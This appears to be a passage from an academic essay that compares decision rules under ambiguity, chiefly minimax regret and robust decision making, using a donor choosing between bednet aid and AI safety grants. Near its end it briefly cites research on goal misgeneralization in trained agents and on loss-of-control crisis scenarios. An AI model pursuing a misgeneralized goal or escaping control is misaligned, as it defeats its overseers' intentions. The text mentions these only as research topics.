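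A more practical defence is that donors know more about their own effect than about the world as a whole. GiveWell can estimate how many deaths a shipment of nets prevents, but nobody can estimate how good the world will be in total. Perhaps people who aim for the best world should therefore attend to their own effect, just as parents do the most good by looking after their own children. This is a reasonable rule of thumb when the effect of a gift depends little on the state of the world. It works badly for insurance, whose value depends on how dangerous the world is, because a donor who looks only at effects with precise estimates will ignore that danger.

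Charities and foundations have a further reason to favor poverty aid, because they spend other people's money. A charity that distributes bed nets can show its donors how many it delivered and roughly how many children survived, but a funder of AI safety research can show only that researchers wrote papers. This accountability protects donors against waste and self-deception, and measurable results make it easier to raise money later. But these are reasons to prefer work that people can check. They would apply equally to a measurable project with ambiguous effects, and they would lose much of their force if donors knew in advance that they were paying for a small chance of preventing a catastrophe.

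Finally, difference-making may matter to people because it gives their lives meaning. Someone who has paid for nets that saved hundreds of children has done something significant with their life, while someone who funds AI safety for decades and turns out not to have affected anything may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing. Greaves and colleagues suspect that this motivates many donors who prefer proven aid. They doubt that it justifies the preference, since these donors usually think their lives are meaningful because they are benevolent. If aversion to ambiguity about one's own effect runs against benevolence, it seems incoherent to look for meaning in acting on it, and they describe the result as a "semi-egoistic halfway house".

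That objection does not apply to everyone. Many people believe that causing a good outcome has moral value beyond raising its probability, just as they blame a drunk driver who kills someone more than one who gets home safely. They also criticize other people's gifts for almost certainly achieving nothing, so they cannot care only about meaning in their own lives. A donor with these beliefs can consistently prefer aid, but not in order to do as much good as possible, which was the original aim of the donor in the running example.

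## Minimax regret

Maxmin expected utility and related rules score each option separately, so their results depended on whether the donor counted the whole world or only the grant's effect. Minimax regret instead scores an option by how far it falls short of the best alternative.

### Savage's rule

The clinic programme saves 300 lives if the government approves it and none otherwise. The alternative is sure to save 120, and the donor has no idea how likely approval is. If the government approves the clinic, a donor who chose the sure programme has saved 180 fewer people than they could have. If it refuses, a donor who chose the clinic has saved 120 fewer. Decision theorists call these shortfalls regrets.

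| Programme | Saved if approved | Saved if refused | Regret if approved | Regret if refused | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 300 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Sure programme | 120 | 120 | 180 | 0 | 180 |

A donor who minimizes the largest regret chooses the clinic. Under Wald's maximin rule the same donor would choose the sure programme, because its worst outcome is 120 lives and the clinic's is none. In general, the regret of an option f in a state s is

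the maximum of u(g(s)) over all available options g, minus u(f(s)).

Savage proposed the rule in 1951, in an article on Wald's statistical theory. The economist Charles Manski, who has done much to revive the rule, recounts in his lecture *Econometrics for Decision Making* (2019) that Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" and complained that it could lead people to ignore any amount of relevant evidence.

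A drug trial illustrates Savage's point. Suppose an old drug cures half of all patients, a new drug might cure any share of them, and a hospital can run a trial before choosing. If the new drug cures only 40%, it can still do well in the trial by luck, so any policy of switching after a good enough trial would cure fewer than half of patients on average. Always prescribing the old drug cures half regardless of how good the new drug is, so a hospital using maximin keeps the old drug whatever the trial finds. Minimax regret also counts the cures lost by keeping the old drug when the new one is better. Manski reports that in common trial designs, minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment that did better in the trial.

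Savage abandoned his own rule. His postulates of 1954 lead to expected utility, and Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded frequentistic devices" of statistics. Economists who study policy choice have viewed the rule more favorably. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of that field, describes minimax as the approach theorists have used most since a 2004 paper by Manski, usually applied to expected regret.

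The word "regret" suggests an emotion, and some theorists mean it that way. Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, models a person who anticipates how they will feel when they learn what they should have done. Anticipated regret is a poor reason for a donor to use the rule, since nobody is likely to find out whether a particular grant prevented an AI catastrophe. Manski instead treats regret as a measure of how much worse a decision is because the decision maker does not know the true state, which a benevolent donor can care about without expecting to feel regret.

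### Regret in each state of the world

Savage's rule compares outcomes state by state, so the donor needs a list of possible states. The three kinds of world from the simple model of insurance are enough. The table gives each grant's regret, measured in lives.

| Grant | Catastrophe whatever the donor does | Catastrophe unless the donor makes the AI grant | No catastrophe either way | Largest regret |
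|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid grant | 0 | 7,999,999,800 | 0 | 7,999,999,800 |
| AI grant | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Minimax regret strongly favours the AI grant, but the calculation uses neither p nor r. In the running example, the grant has between a 1 in a billion and a 1 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe. The table would be the same if the chance were one in a trillion trillion. The donor would even turn down a programme certain to save 3 billion people, because the AI grant's largest regret would then be 3 billion lives and the programme's would be 5 billion.

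Minimax regret gives full weight to any possible state, however unlikely, which is a serious defect for anyone who wants to do as much good as possible. A competent research group and a crank with a theory get the same score if each would save everyone in some conceivable world. Relying on aid's good record doesn't avoid the problem, because a child who survives thanks to the aid grant might grow up to prevent a catastrophe that nobody else would have prevented. Once the donor includes that possibility, the AI grant's largest regret is also about 8 billion lives, and the choice depends on the details of two very unlikely scenarios.

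Statisticians rarely run into this problem, because their states are usually unknown quantities such as a drug's cure rate. The outcome in each state is an average over many patients, so rare successes count only in proportion to how often they happen. The donor can avoid the problem the same way by treating each prior as a state.

### Regret under each prior

The expected regret of an option under a prior P is then

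the maximum of E_P[u(g)] over all available options g, minus E_P[u(f)].

The next table applies this at the four corners of the donor's set of priors. Priors inside the set give smaller regrets than the largest ones in the table.

| Prior | Aid grant saves | AI grant saves | Regret of aid | Regret of AI grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1%, r = 1 in 1,000,000 | 200 | 8 | 0 | 192 |
| p = 0.1%, r = 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 80 | 0 | 120 |
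| p = 10%, r = 1 in 1,000,000 | 200 | 800 | 600 | 0 |
| p = 10%, r = 1 in 100,000 | 200 | 8,000 | 7,800 | 0 |

In expectation, aid can save up to 7,800 fewer lives than the AI grant, while the AI grant can save at most 192 fewer than aid, so a donor who minimizes the largest expected regret chooses the AI grant. A maxmin donor with the same priors who counts only the grant's effect chooses aid.

The donor no longer has to decide between rating the world and rating the grant's own effect. Let W be the expected number of survivors without any grant. Under the most favourable prior for the AI grant, the world has W + 8,000 survivors after the AI grant and W + 200 after the aid grant, and the difference is 7,800 whatever W is. The differences in W between priors, which reversed maxmin's verdict, therefore cancel. The donor's past gifts cancel for the same reason. So does the special role of doing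 nothing, and a donor who advises a foundation will recommend the same grant whichever one the foundation was planning to make. (All this assumes that every life counts equally. If the donor applied a curved function to the total number of survivors, W would matter again.)

The result depends heavily on the most optimistic prior. With aid fixed at 200 lives, the AI grant has the smaller largest regret whenever its lowest and highest values add up to more than 400. Because the AI grant does no harm, its regret never exceeds 200, so a single prior under which it saves more than 400 lives is enough for minimax regret to choose it. If r can be as high as 1 in 100,000, the donor chooses the AI grant if she admits a baseline probability above about 0.49%. A donor who admits nothing above the superforecasters' median of 0.38% chooses aid, because the AI grant then saves at most 304 lives and the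 largest regrets are 104 for aid and 192 for the AI grant.

Comparing the sum with 400 is the same as comparing the midpoint of the range with 200, so in this choice minimax regret agrees with alpha-maxmin at a weight of 50% on the lowest value. Most people are more cautious than that with Ellsberg's urns. If the choice is between betting on red from the known urn and betting on red from the unknown one, each bet can fall short of the other by up to $50, so a regret minimizer is indifferent. The rule therefore does not reproduce the usual preference for the known urn, at least when those are the only two bets on offer, and it is a poor way for a donor to express a dislike of unknown probabilities.

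Minimax regret reflects concern about the size of mistakes. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticizes the habit in medicine of keeping the established treatment until a trial rejects the hypothesis that the new one is no better. This habit guards more closely against wrongly adopting the new treatment than against wrongly keeping the old one, and it ignores how much harm either mistake would do. Donors who require proof before giving to a charity apply a similar standard. In the running example, wrongly making the AI grant loses at most 192 lives, while wrongly making the aid grant loses up to 7,800. But the larger figure rests on forecasts and guesses, and the smaller one mostly on trials and surveys, so a sceptic can fairly reply that the comparison gives the guesses too much credit.

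The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung partly answer that complaint in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013). They give each prior a weight between 0 and 1, with at least one prior at 1, and multiply each expected regret by the prior's weight before taking the largest. If the donor gives the most pessimistic prior in the table a weight of 1, the rule favours aid when the prior worth 8,000 lives has a weight below about 2.5% and the prior worth 800 lives has a weight below 32%. Halpern and Leung also explain how to set the weights from data, according to how probable each prior made the observations. They stress that this works only when a stable process generates the data, as with repeated tosses of the same coin. A donor weighing forecasts of an AI catastrophe would have to choose the weights by judgement, as in the smooth model.

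Hayashi and Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, derived a slightly different version of expected regret from axioms. The decision maker works out the regret in each state and then averages over the states using the prior. This compares the donor with someone who knows what will happen, whereas the table compares the donor with someone who knows only the right probabilities. Under the prior most favourable to the AI grant, a person with perfect foresight would make that grant in the one case in a million where it prevents a catastrophe and the aid grant otherwise, and would save 8,200 lives on average. Aid falls short of that by 8,000 and the AI grant by 200, so the rule still favours the AI grant. Halpern and Leung point out that the averaged version gives the same choices as expected utility when the set contains a single prior, and the same choices as Savage's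 original rule when it contains every conceivable prior. The averaged version and the one used in the table give different choices when the donor can divide the money.

### Dividing the grant

Suppose the donor gives a share s of the million to AI work and the rest to aid, and each dollar does as much good as the last. Under the most pessimistic prior, every dollar should have gone to aid, and the donor loses 192s lives. Under the most optimistic prior, every dollar should have gone to AI work, and the donor loses 7,800(1 − s). Raising s increases one loss and reduces the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

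192s = 7,800(1 − s), which gives s = 7,800 ÷ 7,992, or 97.6%.

The donor gives about $976,000 to AI work and $24,000 to aid, which saves about five lives. The largest regret falls from 192 to 187. (An alpha-maxmin donor switches to aid at a weight of 97.6% as well, because both calculations use the same two gaps.)

Manski worked out this result for a health planner who chooses between treatments A and B and knows only a lower and an upper limit, L and U, for the average outcome of each. If neither treatment is certain to be better, minimax regret assigns treatment B to the fraction

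(U_B − L_A) ÷ [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

of patients, and treatment A to the others. Giving everyone A risks the whole loss if B is better, and giving everyone B risks the whole loss if A is better. A divided allocation is certain to treat some people wrongly but limits how bad the mistake can be. Manski compares it to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. A maximin planner, by contrast, gives everyone the treatment with the higher lower limit, just as the maxmin donor gave everything to aid.

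How much the donor divides depends on the range of values for the AI grant.

| Range for the AI grant, in lives | Choice if the donor cannot divide | Share to AI work if the donor can | Largest regret after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 8,000 (running example) | AI grant | 97.6% | 187 |
| 101 to 800 (medians of the two forecasting groups) | AI grant | 85.8% | 85 |
| 8 to 800 (baseline capped at 1%) | AI grant | 75.8% | 145 |
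| 80 to 320 (as uncertain as the DRC nets) | Either | 50% | 60 |
| 8 to 304 (baseline capped at 0.38%) | Aid grant | 35.1% | 67 |

The share given to AI work changes gradually as the range changes, which is attractive when informed people disagree about the range. Two donors who cap the baseline at 0.38% and at 1% make opposite choices if each has to pick one grant. If they can divide the money, the first gives 35% to AI work and the second gives 76%. Because AI grants of the same kind do well or badly together, a thousand donors who each divide their money this way also minimize their combined regret.

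A donor who can't split a gift could let chance decide, with a 97.6% probability of making the AI grant. Under every prior, this saves the same expected number of lives as splitting the gift in that proportion. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that a minimax-regret planner who faces ambiguity about two options always randomizes in this way when allowed to. This is odd advice for a single donor, who still ends up making one whole grant and may wonder why the lottery was worth holding.

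Minimax regret can also justify gathering information before choosing. Halpern and Leung use the example of a robot that falls downstairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes and has broken either one of them, which the client will accept, or ten, which the client won't. Carrying on is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are, going back for new cakes is worth 0 either way, and opening the box to count before deciding is worth 5,001 or −4,999. Carrying on and going back each have a largest regret of 10,000, while counting has a largest regret of 4,999. Minimax regret therefore favors counting, whereas maximin favors going back. The donor could likewise pay for a study that reveals which prior is right. The largest regret would arise if the optimistic prior were correct, because every $1,000 taken from the AI grant to fund the study would then mean 8 fewer lives saved. A perfectly reliable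 study would be better than dividing the grant only if it cost less than about $23,000, and nobody knows how to carry out such a study.

The case for dividing the money depends on measuring regret against the best expected value under each prior. If the donor instead averages regret across states, as in Hayashi's and Stoye's version, practically the whole million goes to AI work. By that measure, the AI grant falls short by about 200 lives under every prior, and moving even 1% of the money to aid raises the largest shortfall to 278. A donor who wants to divide the money therefore has to defend the first definition of regret as well as the minimax regret rule.

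### How a third option changes the choice

Suppose the donor has a third use for the million, a gamble on speeding up AI development. Under the most pessimistic prior about the AI grant, which has the lowest baseline, the gamble saves 9,000 lives through earlier medical advances. Under the most optimistic prior, which has the highest baseline, it loses 20,000 lives through added danger.

| Option | Saves under low prior | Saves under high prior | Regret under low prior | Regret under high prior | Largest regret |
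|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid grant | 200 | 200 | 8,800 | 7,800 | 8,800 |
| AI grant | 8 | 8,000 | 8,992 | 0 | 8,992 |
| Gamble | 9,000 | −20,000 | 0 | 28,000 | 28,000 |

The donor rejects the gamble, which has by far the largest regret, but now prefers aid to the AI grant, even though neither grant has changed and the donor has learned nothing new about malaria or AI.

The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954, and it is still the main one. He thought that under a reasonable rule, the presence of an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Economists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) had already studied rules for choice without probabilities by asking which axioms of this kind they satisfy. Hurwicz and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proposed a similar condition, and *Decision-Making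 with Belief Functions* (2018) cites the violation as a convincing reason to reject minimax regret. Maxmin avoids this problem because an option's lowest expected utility is the same whatever else is available. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that a regret minimizer does not rank options and only makes a choice from each list.

The dependence on the list of options extends beyond contrived cases. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that if an option is the best one in at least one scenario, adding a new option with suitable costs can make it the minimax-regret choice. An adviser who wanted the donor's money to go to aid would only need to add a long shot with a large enough potential benefit to the list.

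Ordinary grants can have the same effect. The earlier donor, who is unsure whether technical research or regulation matters more, is an example. Research saves 8 lives under one prior and 600 under the other, regulation does the reverse, and aid saves 200 under both. If only research and aid are available, the largest regrets are 192 for research and 400 for aid, so the donor funds research. Once regulation is also available, research and regulation each have a largest regret of 592, because either could save 592 fewer lives than the other. Aid's largest regret stays at 400, so adding a second promising way to reduce AI risk moves the donor from AI risk reduction to aid.

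Even with Ellsberg's urns, the result changes when more bets are available. If the person can bet on either colour from either urn, a bet on the unknown urn can fall short of the best bet by $100, but a bet on the known urn by only $50, so the person is no longer indifferent and prefers the known urn.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that only some new options can do this. Stoye's axioms include independence of never strictly optimal alternatives, which means that adding an option that is not strictly the best in any state changes nothing. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses the same axiom in its version of the rule for people who learn from data. *Maximin Safety* (2015) concludes that a regret minimizer is immune to the decoy effect, in which people come to prefer one product to another because a seller has added a third that is plainly worse than one of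 them. The gamble is not a decoy in this sense, since under the low prior it would save 45 times as many people as aid. With the other figures unchanged, the AI grant remains the choice until the gamble saves more than 7,808 lives under the low prior.

Chernoff's word "undesirable" is therefore a little unfair to the gamble, because if catastrophe is unlikely, a donor who chooses either grant instead misses an enormous opportunity. But the donor misses it with both grants, and it is hard to see why a loss the donor has already decided to accept should determine which grant is better.

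Manski's defence is more general. He notes that Chernoff offered no argument for his condition beyond his own feeling that a reasonable rule should satisfy it, and that the economist Amartya Sen later argued that such axioms cannot be judged apart from the context of the choice. For Manski, what matters is whether breaking the axiom reduces welfare. He adds that when only one option minimizes the largest regret, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. The donor who moves from the AI grant to aid has made a strange choice, but no other available grant would have been better in every state.

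That defence assumes the donor has listed every possibility, including ways to combine the options. A donor who can divide the million between all three would give about 24% to the gamble, 76% to the AI grant and nothing to aid. This saves about 2,190 lives under the low prior and 1,190 under the high one, compared with 200 from aid under either. The split works because the gamble does well when the AI grant does little, and the AI grant does well when the gamble does harm. By Manski's standard, choosing aid was a mistake if division was possible. Similarly, a donor who can divide money between research and regulation gives half to each instead of switching to aid, which lowers the largest regret from 400 to 296. Allowing division removes some of the strangest results, though adding an option still changes how much each of the others receives. The three-way split also has the unwelcome result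 that the donor spends $240,000 on making AI arrive sooner.

Stoye treats violations of independence, where a person's choices depend on the list in this way, as evidence that the person perceives ambiguity. This helps economists detect ambiguity in behaviour, but it doesn't excuse the violation, because a maxmin donor also perceives ambiguity and the list doesn't affect their choices.

Perhaps the best defence is that, in practice, some funders do choose from a fixed list. A foundation that must fund one of ten proposals can sensibly ask how badly each choice could compare with the other nine. An individual donor could give to almost anything, so the regret of every familiar charity depends on the best project anyone can describe under each prior. Before using minimax regret, such a donor would have to decide which projects belong on the list, and the rule doesn't help with that. The donor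 in the running example can limit the list to two grants only because the example stipulates them.

### Minimax regret in recent work on AI

There appears to be little work from 2025 or 2026 that applies minimax regret to AI policy, and the nearest papers deal with other questions. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, ask whether AI will become better than people at problems that more data of the same kind can't solve, such as predicting what would have happened to patients who received a different treatment. They see no sign of it so far, and they do not discuss how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. They do rely on a principle that applies to the donor's problem, which is that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. The donor's answer is only as credible as the cap placed on the baseline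 probability. A cap of 0.38% clearly favours aid, and a cap of 10% just as clearly favours the AI grant.

Engineers have used minimax regret to train AI systems. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) concerns agents that learn a goal which matches the intended one during training but differs from it in new situations. It proposes training the agent against an adversary that looks for situations where the agent's expected regret is greatest. This method is meant to make a particular system safer and has no bearing on how a donor should compare AI safety work with bednets.

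Climate policy gives a better idea of what applying minimax regret to AI spending would require. Several dozen groups run climate models, nobody can show which model is best, and most studies average them. In a 2021 paper, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio instead treated each credible model as possibly correct and used minimax regret to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) takes a similar approach. It finds the best policy for each state of the world, calculates how far each candidate policy falls short of it, and chooses the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. As its title indicates, accounting for the uncertainty favours faster cuts.

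Both studies start from models that estimate welfare under each policy in each state. The donor has forecasts of p but no comparable model for r. With p capped at 1%, the maximum regret of choosing aid is 600 lives if r can be as high as 1 in 100,000. If r is never more than 1 in 400,000, the AI grant saves at most 200 lives, and choosing aid involves no regret.

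## Robust decision making

A doner who has no model of r can still try out many values of it and see where each grant does badly. Analysts at RAND, where Ellsberg had worked, developed this idea into a method around 2000 and named it robust decision making (RDM). Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, designed it for what they call deep uncertainty. Analysts face deep uncertainty when they don't know, or the people affected can't agree on, how the world works, how probable different outcomes are, or how to value the results. Deep uncertainty therefore includes disagreement about values as well as ambiguity. Lempert and his colleagues think any single forecast of the distant future is bound to be wrong, and a policy tuned to a best guess may fail when something else happens. They look for a strategy that does reasonably well in most plausible futures, even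 if it is the best in few of them.

### How the method works

The analyst first works with the people who have a stake in the decision to list the available actions, the uncertain factors outside anyone's control, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them. A computer model then calculates the result of each action in many futures, each defined by one combination of values for the uncertain factors. Lempert and colleagues recommend using hundreds to millions of futures.

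*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) illustrates the method with a study by Robalino and Lempert (2000) of when governments should subsidize energy-saving technology as well as taxing carbon. They compared a tax, a subsidy, and a combination of the two in a simulated economy whose members choose how much energy to use and which technologies to adopt. Some inputs were well known, such as the preindustrial carbon dioxide concentration of 280 parts per million, but for others the data gave only a range. There were far too many possible combinations to run, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 to represent the rest. Robalino and Lempert then identified the five factors that mattered most to the decision, varied those, and scored each policy in each future by its regret, here how far it fell short of the best of the three policies in that future.

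They found that the combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people differed in their preferences and if either the technology became cheaper as more people used it or people learned about it by adopting it. They also mapped which policy was better for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy with these features. The combined policy was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or large.

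With more factors, the conditions under which a policy fails are hard to see by eye. Analysts find them by scenario discovery, usually with an algorithm called PRIM. As *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) explains, PRIM starts with a box containing every simulated future and removes a small percentage of them at a time. The analyst stops when the policy fails in most of the futures left in the box. Each side of the box is a limit on one factor, so the result is easy to put into words, such as "the policy fails when growth is above 3% and the new technology costs more than expected".

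The analyst uses the failures to design better options and runs the simulation again. In a 2003 demonstration on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, Lempert and colleagues found that no fixed near-term strategy, from staying the course to a crash effort, was robust. They then turned to strategies that set an environmental milestone and let later decision makers adjust their efforts to meet it, and eventually to one with a "safety valve" that relaxes the milestone if meeting it becomes too expensive.

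The last step is to show decision makers the remaining trade-offs. In a 2006 paper that Mogensen and Thorstad quote, Lempert and his co-authors wrote that RDM "does not determine the best strategy".

### The two grants across many futures

In the running example, the actions are the two grants, the uncertain factors are p and r, and the measure is expected lives saved. The relationship is the formula for the AI grant's expected lives saved, 8 billion × p × r. The AI grant saves fewer expected lives than aid wherever p × r is below 1 in 40 million. The failure line, where the two grants are equal, is a straight diagonal on a chart with logarithmic axes for p and r.

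PRIM's boxes fit a diagonal boundary badly. Suppose the donor simulates futures spread evenly over the chart. The box "p is below 0.25%" contains no successes, but it captures only 44% of the failures. The box "p is below 0.75%" captures 85% of the failures, but 13% of the futures in it are successes. Analysts call the share of all failures that a box captures its coverage, and the share of futures in the box that are failures its density. They usually have to trade one against the other. *Thinking Outside the Box* evaluates scenario discovery algorithms that can draw slanted boundaries. The donor doesn't need an algorithm for only two factors, but r is a product of several others, and an analysis that separated them would need one.

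Splitting the money between the grants makes failures less severe but does not move the failure line. Half a million to each saves 100 lives plus half of what the AI grant would have saved, which is more than 200 only if the AI grant alone would have saved more than 200. To move the line, the donor needs a project that does some good whether or not a catastrophe is likely. Suppose a project reduces the risk half as much as the AI grant does and also saves 150 lives by making hospital computers harder to attack. It would beat aid wherever the AI grant would save more than 100 lives, so its failure line is at 1 in 80 million. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, which favors projects of this kind.

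### Whether the method does without probabilities

To run a simulation, the donor has to decide which values of p and r to try. If the donor samples both evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that every doubling gets the same share of the futures, the AI grant beats aid in about 55% of them. If the donor samples both evenly on an ordinary scale, the AI grant beats aid in about 95%. Capping p at 1% lowers these figures to 18% and 50%.

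The failure line is in the same place in all four simulations. The donor can draw it without any probabilities, but must choose a way to measure the chart to say how much of it lies on each side, and that measure plays the role a probability would have played. A report that an option "succeeds in 95% of futures" therefore means little until the analyst explains how the futures were chosen.

Mogensen and Thorstad trace this difficulty to the method's precursors. Lempert has cited the domain criterion, which the operations researcher Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s, as an inspiration. Starr gave every possible assignment of probabilities equal weight and chose the option that was best under the largest share of them. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, who wrote the standard early paper on robustness in 1972, acknowledged that their measure was equivalent to treating all outcomes as equally probable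 and assigning a value of 1 to each acceptable outcome and 0 to every other.

If the weights on the priors are themselves probabilities, Savage's objection applies. The donor can average the priors into one, and then has no reason not to maximize expected utility. The AI grant's value would then depend on the scale used for sampling, as it did in the first calculations with the example. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that a measure over a set is a probability only if exactly one member of the set is true. Some philosophers think that when evidence is poor, no single prior is correct and the right response is the whole set. On that view, 55% is the share of the set that favours the AI grant, not the probability that the grant is better.

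They are unsure how convincing this reply is. People who use RDM often call probabilities "unknown", which implies that a correct probability exists. The reply also fails when the futures are ways the world could turn out, as in most RDM studies, because exactly one of them will be true. Even where the reply succeeds, it gives the donor no reason to prefer one scale to the other.

Probabilities are more defensible when the donor uses them last, as in Robalino and Lempert's map. The donor first finds the failure line, then asks how probable the futures beyond it would have to be to change the choice. For example, a neutral donor needs just over a 2.4% chance that the optimistic prior is correct to choose the AI grant, as shown earlier. The donor must still judge whether 2.4% is plausible.

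### Choosing a threshold

RDM studies often score an option by the share of futures in which its result is good enough. This is a satisficing measure. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean settling on an option that meets one's standards instead of searching for the best. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes "robust satisficing" as a standard of rational choice when probabilities are too uncertain to rely on. The decision maker fixes what counts as good enough and picks the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

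The table shows how often each grant meets several possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Aid, logarithmic sampling | AI grant, logarithmic sampling | Aid, ordinary sampling | AI grant, ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves at least 100 lives | 100% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| Saves at least 200 lives | 100% | 55% | 100% | 95% |
| Saves at least 400 lives | 0% | 40% | 0% | 88% |
| Regret of at most 100 lives | 54% | 70% | 9% | 98% |
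| Regret of at most 200 lives | 60% | 100% | 12% | 100% |

If the threshold is a number of lives saved, aid wins at 200 and loses at 201, however the donor samples. At thresholds below 8 lives, the two grants tie because both always pass. A threshold based on regret favours the AI grant in every row, for the same reason that minimax regret does. RDM studies usually define a robust strategy as one with small regret, and Mogensen and Thorstad know of no guidance on how small it should be.

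They argue against using regret for this purpose at all, comparing the choice to an election in which each prior in the set is a voter. Under Starr's criterion, every voter names one favourite, so similar candidates can split the vote. On the logarithmic scale, the AI grant beats aid by 55% to 45%. If the AI grant comes in two nearly identical versions, each slightly better in half of the favourable futures, each version gets about 27.5% and aid wins. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which voters endorse every candidate they find acceptable, so a near-copy takes no votes from the original.

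This protection holds only if the standard of acceptability is fixed. With a regret threshold, a new option can raise the best achievable result, so that options that used to meet the threshold now fail it. This is the same problem with irrelevant alternatives. Lempert and colleagues prefer regret because decision makers want strategies that won't look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think protection against spoilers matters more, since it is largely arbitrary whether something counts as one option or as two variants of it.

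They add that an outcome can be catastrophic even when regret is zero. If it were already too late to stop a runaway greenhouse effect from making the planet uninhabitable, no available policy would do better than any other, so there would be no regret. They recommend an absolute threshold for risks of this kind.

This is good advice for a government whose policy can change the risk substantially, but not for a donor making a million-dollar grant. Suppose the donor counts a future as acceptable if expected deaths from an AI catastrophe, minus any lives aid saves, are at most 80 million, which corresponds to p of 1%. On the logarithmic scale, half of all futures are acceptable before the donor gives anything. The AI grant makes about one more future in 1.2 million acceptable, and the aid grant about one in 1.8 million. A simulation of 10,000 futures would almost certainly show no difference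 between the grants.

The tiny difference is also unreliable. A pass-or-fail measure counts a grant's effect only in futures where the grant moves the world across the threshold, so only futures already next to the threshold matter. If the donor lowers the threshold to 40 million deaths, or p of 0.5%, the aid grant moves more futures across it than the AI grant does. The donor has no reason to care especially about a world that is one life short of either figure.

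The donor could instead set the threshold for the grant's own effect, as GiveWell does when it requires a minimum cost-effectiveness. This gives a clear answer, but the answer depends largely on the threshold. A donor who sets it at what proven aid achieves has chosen aid before simulating any futures. Judging a grant by its own effect also makes the donor a difference-maker, with the problems that Greaves and colleagues found in that attitude, although a funder of many projects could avoid some of them by setting one threshold for the whole portfolio.

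### A norm of its own, or a shortcut

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether the advice to satisfice robustly is a criterion of rightness or a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness states what makes a choice correct, while a decision procedure is a shortcut that tends to produce good choices for people with limited time and information. Someone can follow a shortcut without thinking that it defines a good choice.

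Lempert and his co-authors have encouraged the second reading by writing that the claim that RDM improves decisions needs empirical testing. But we judge a shortcut by its track record, and RDM has had about two decades to influence policies whose effects will take generations to appear. Researchers have studied how decision makers use and perceive the tools, but they cannot yet tell whether the long-run results are better. There is evidence that conventional forecasting fails under deep uncertainty, but this would support any number of alternatives, including ones nobody has invented. Mogensen and Thorstad also doubt that general knowledge of human psychology can fill the gap, because if we knew which procedures work over such long periods, we would not be so uncertain.

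They conclude that the appeal of robust satisficing must come mostly from intuitions about what makes a choice reasonable. The main intuition is that it seems unwise to choose a policy because it is optimal under one's best guess when it would be terrible under many other probabilities that the evidence allows. The same intuition counts against maxmin and alpha-maxmin, since they ignore the moderate priors. It supports caring about robustness but does not require a threshold, since Starr's criterion is robust without one.

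Robust satisficing also has a defect as a complete rule of choice. Two options can meet the threshold in the same share of futures even though one saves more lives in every future, and a donor who looked only at the shares would be indifferent between them. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore suggest treating robust satisficing as a necessary condition for a rational choice and settling ties on other grounds. They reach no firm verdict on the norm. The strongest obstacle they see is that many voting methods exist besides these two, and some without a threshold may be better than approval voting.

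### Applications to AI policy

Apparently no published study has simulated thousands of AI futures to compare ways of spending money on safety. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) come closest to applying RDM's principles to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They want governments to stop ranking AI risks by likelihood and instead ask which capabilities, such as the power to shut down a model running on rented computers, would be useful in many different crises. They built scenarios for four classes of threat: power concentration, loss of control, and the use of AI in biological and in cyber attacks. Within each class they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended, giving eight combinations.

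The team then judged whether each capability would help in each scenario, how effective it would be and what harm it might do to others, and counted the share of scenarios in which it passed. This is a satisficing measure based on people's judgements instead of a simulation. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under every rule the team tried except one, which counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, containing a model already in use passed in 32% of scenarios, the highest share, while mobilizing institutions passed in 4%. If most rules agree, a government could start preparing before it had decided how cautious to be.

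Mengesha and colleagues treat their ranking as tentative, because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with no more than two raters for each. They present the absence of weights on scenarios as a strength, but counting every scenario equally is itself a weighting, and so is their decision to take the more severe scenario when several fit. They acknowledge the danger, noting that twelve of the fifteen scenarios the US Federal Emergency Management Agency once used for planning involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Varying the features systematically lets other people see the weighting and argue about it.

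*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) is closer to the donor's question, because it concerns how much to devote to safety before knowing how effective safety work will be. It looks for a fixed division of computing power among research, safety and customers, given uncertainty about features such as how productive safety work is and whether its results carry over to stronger models. It applies minimax regret to thirteen handpicked states (a baseline, nine that each change one feature, and three that combine unfavorable changes), selecting the division whose worst regret is smallest. This requires a model of safety productivity, which is roughly what the donor lacks for r.

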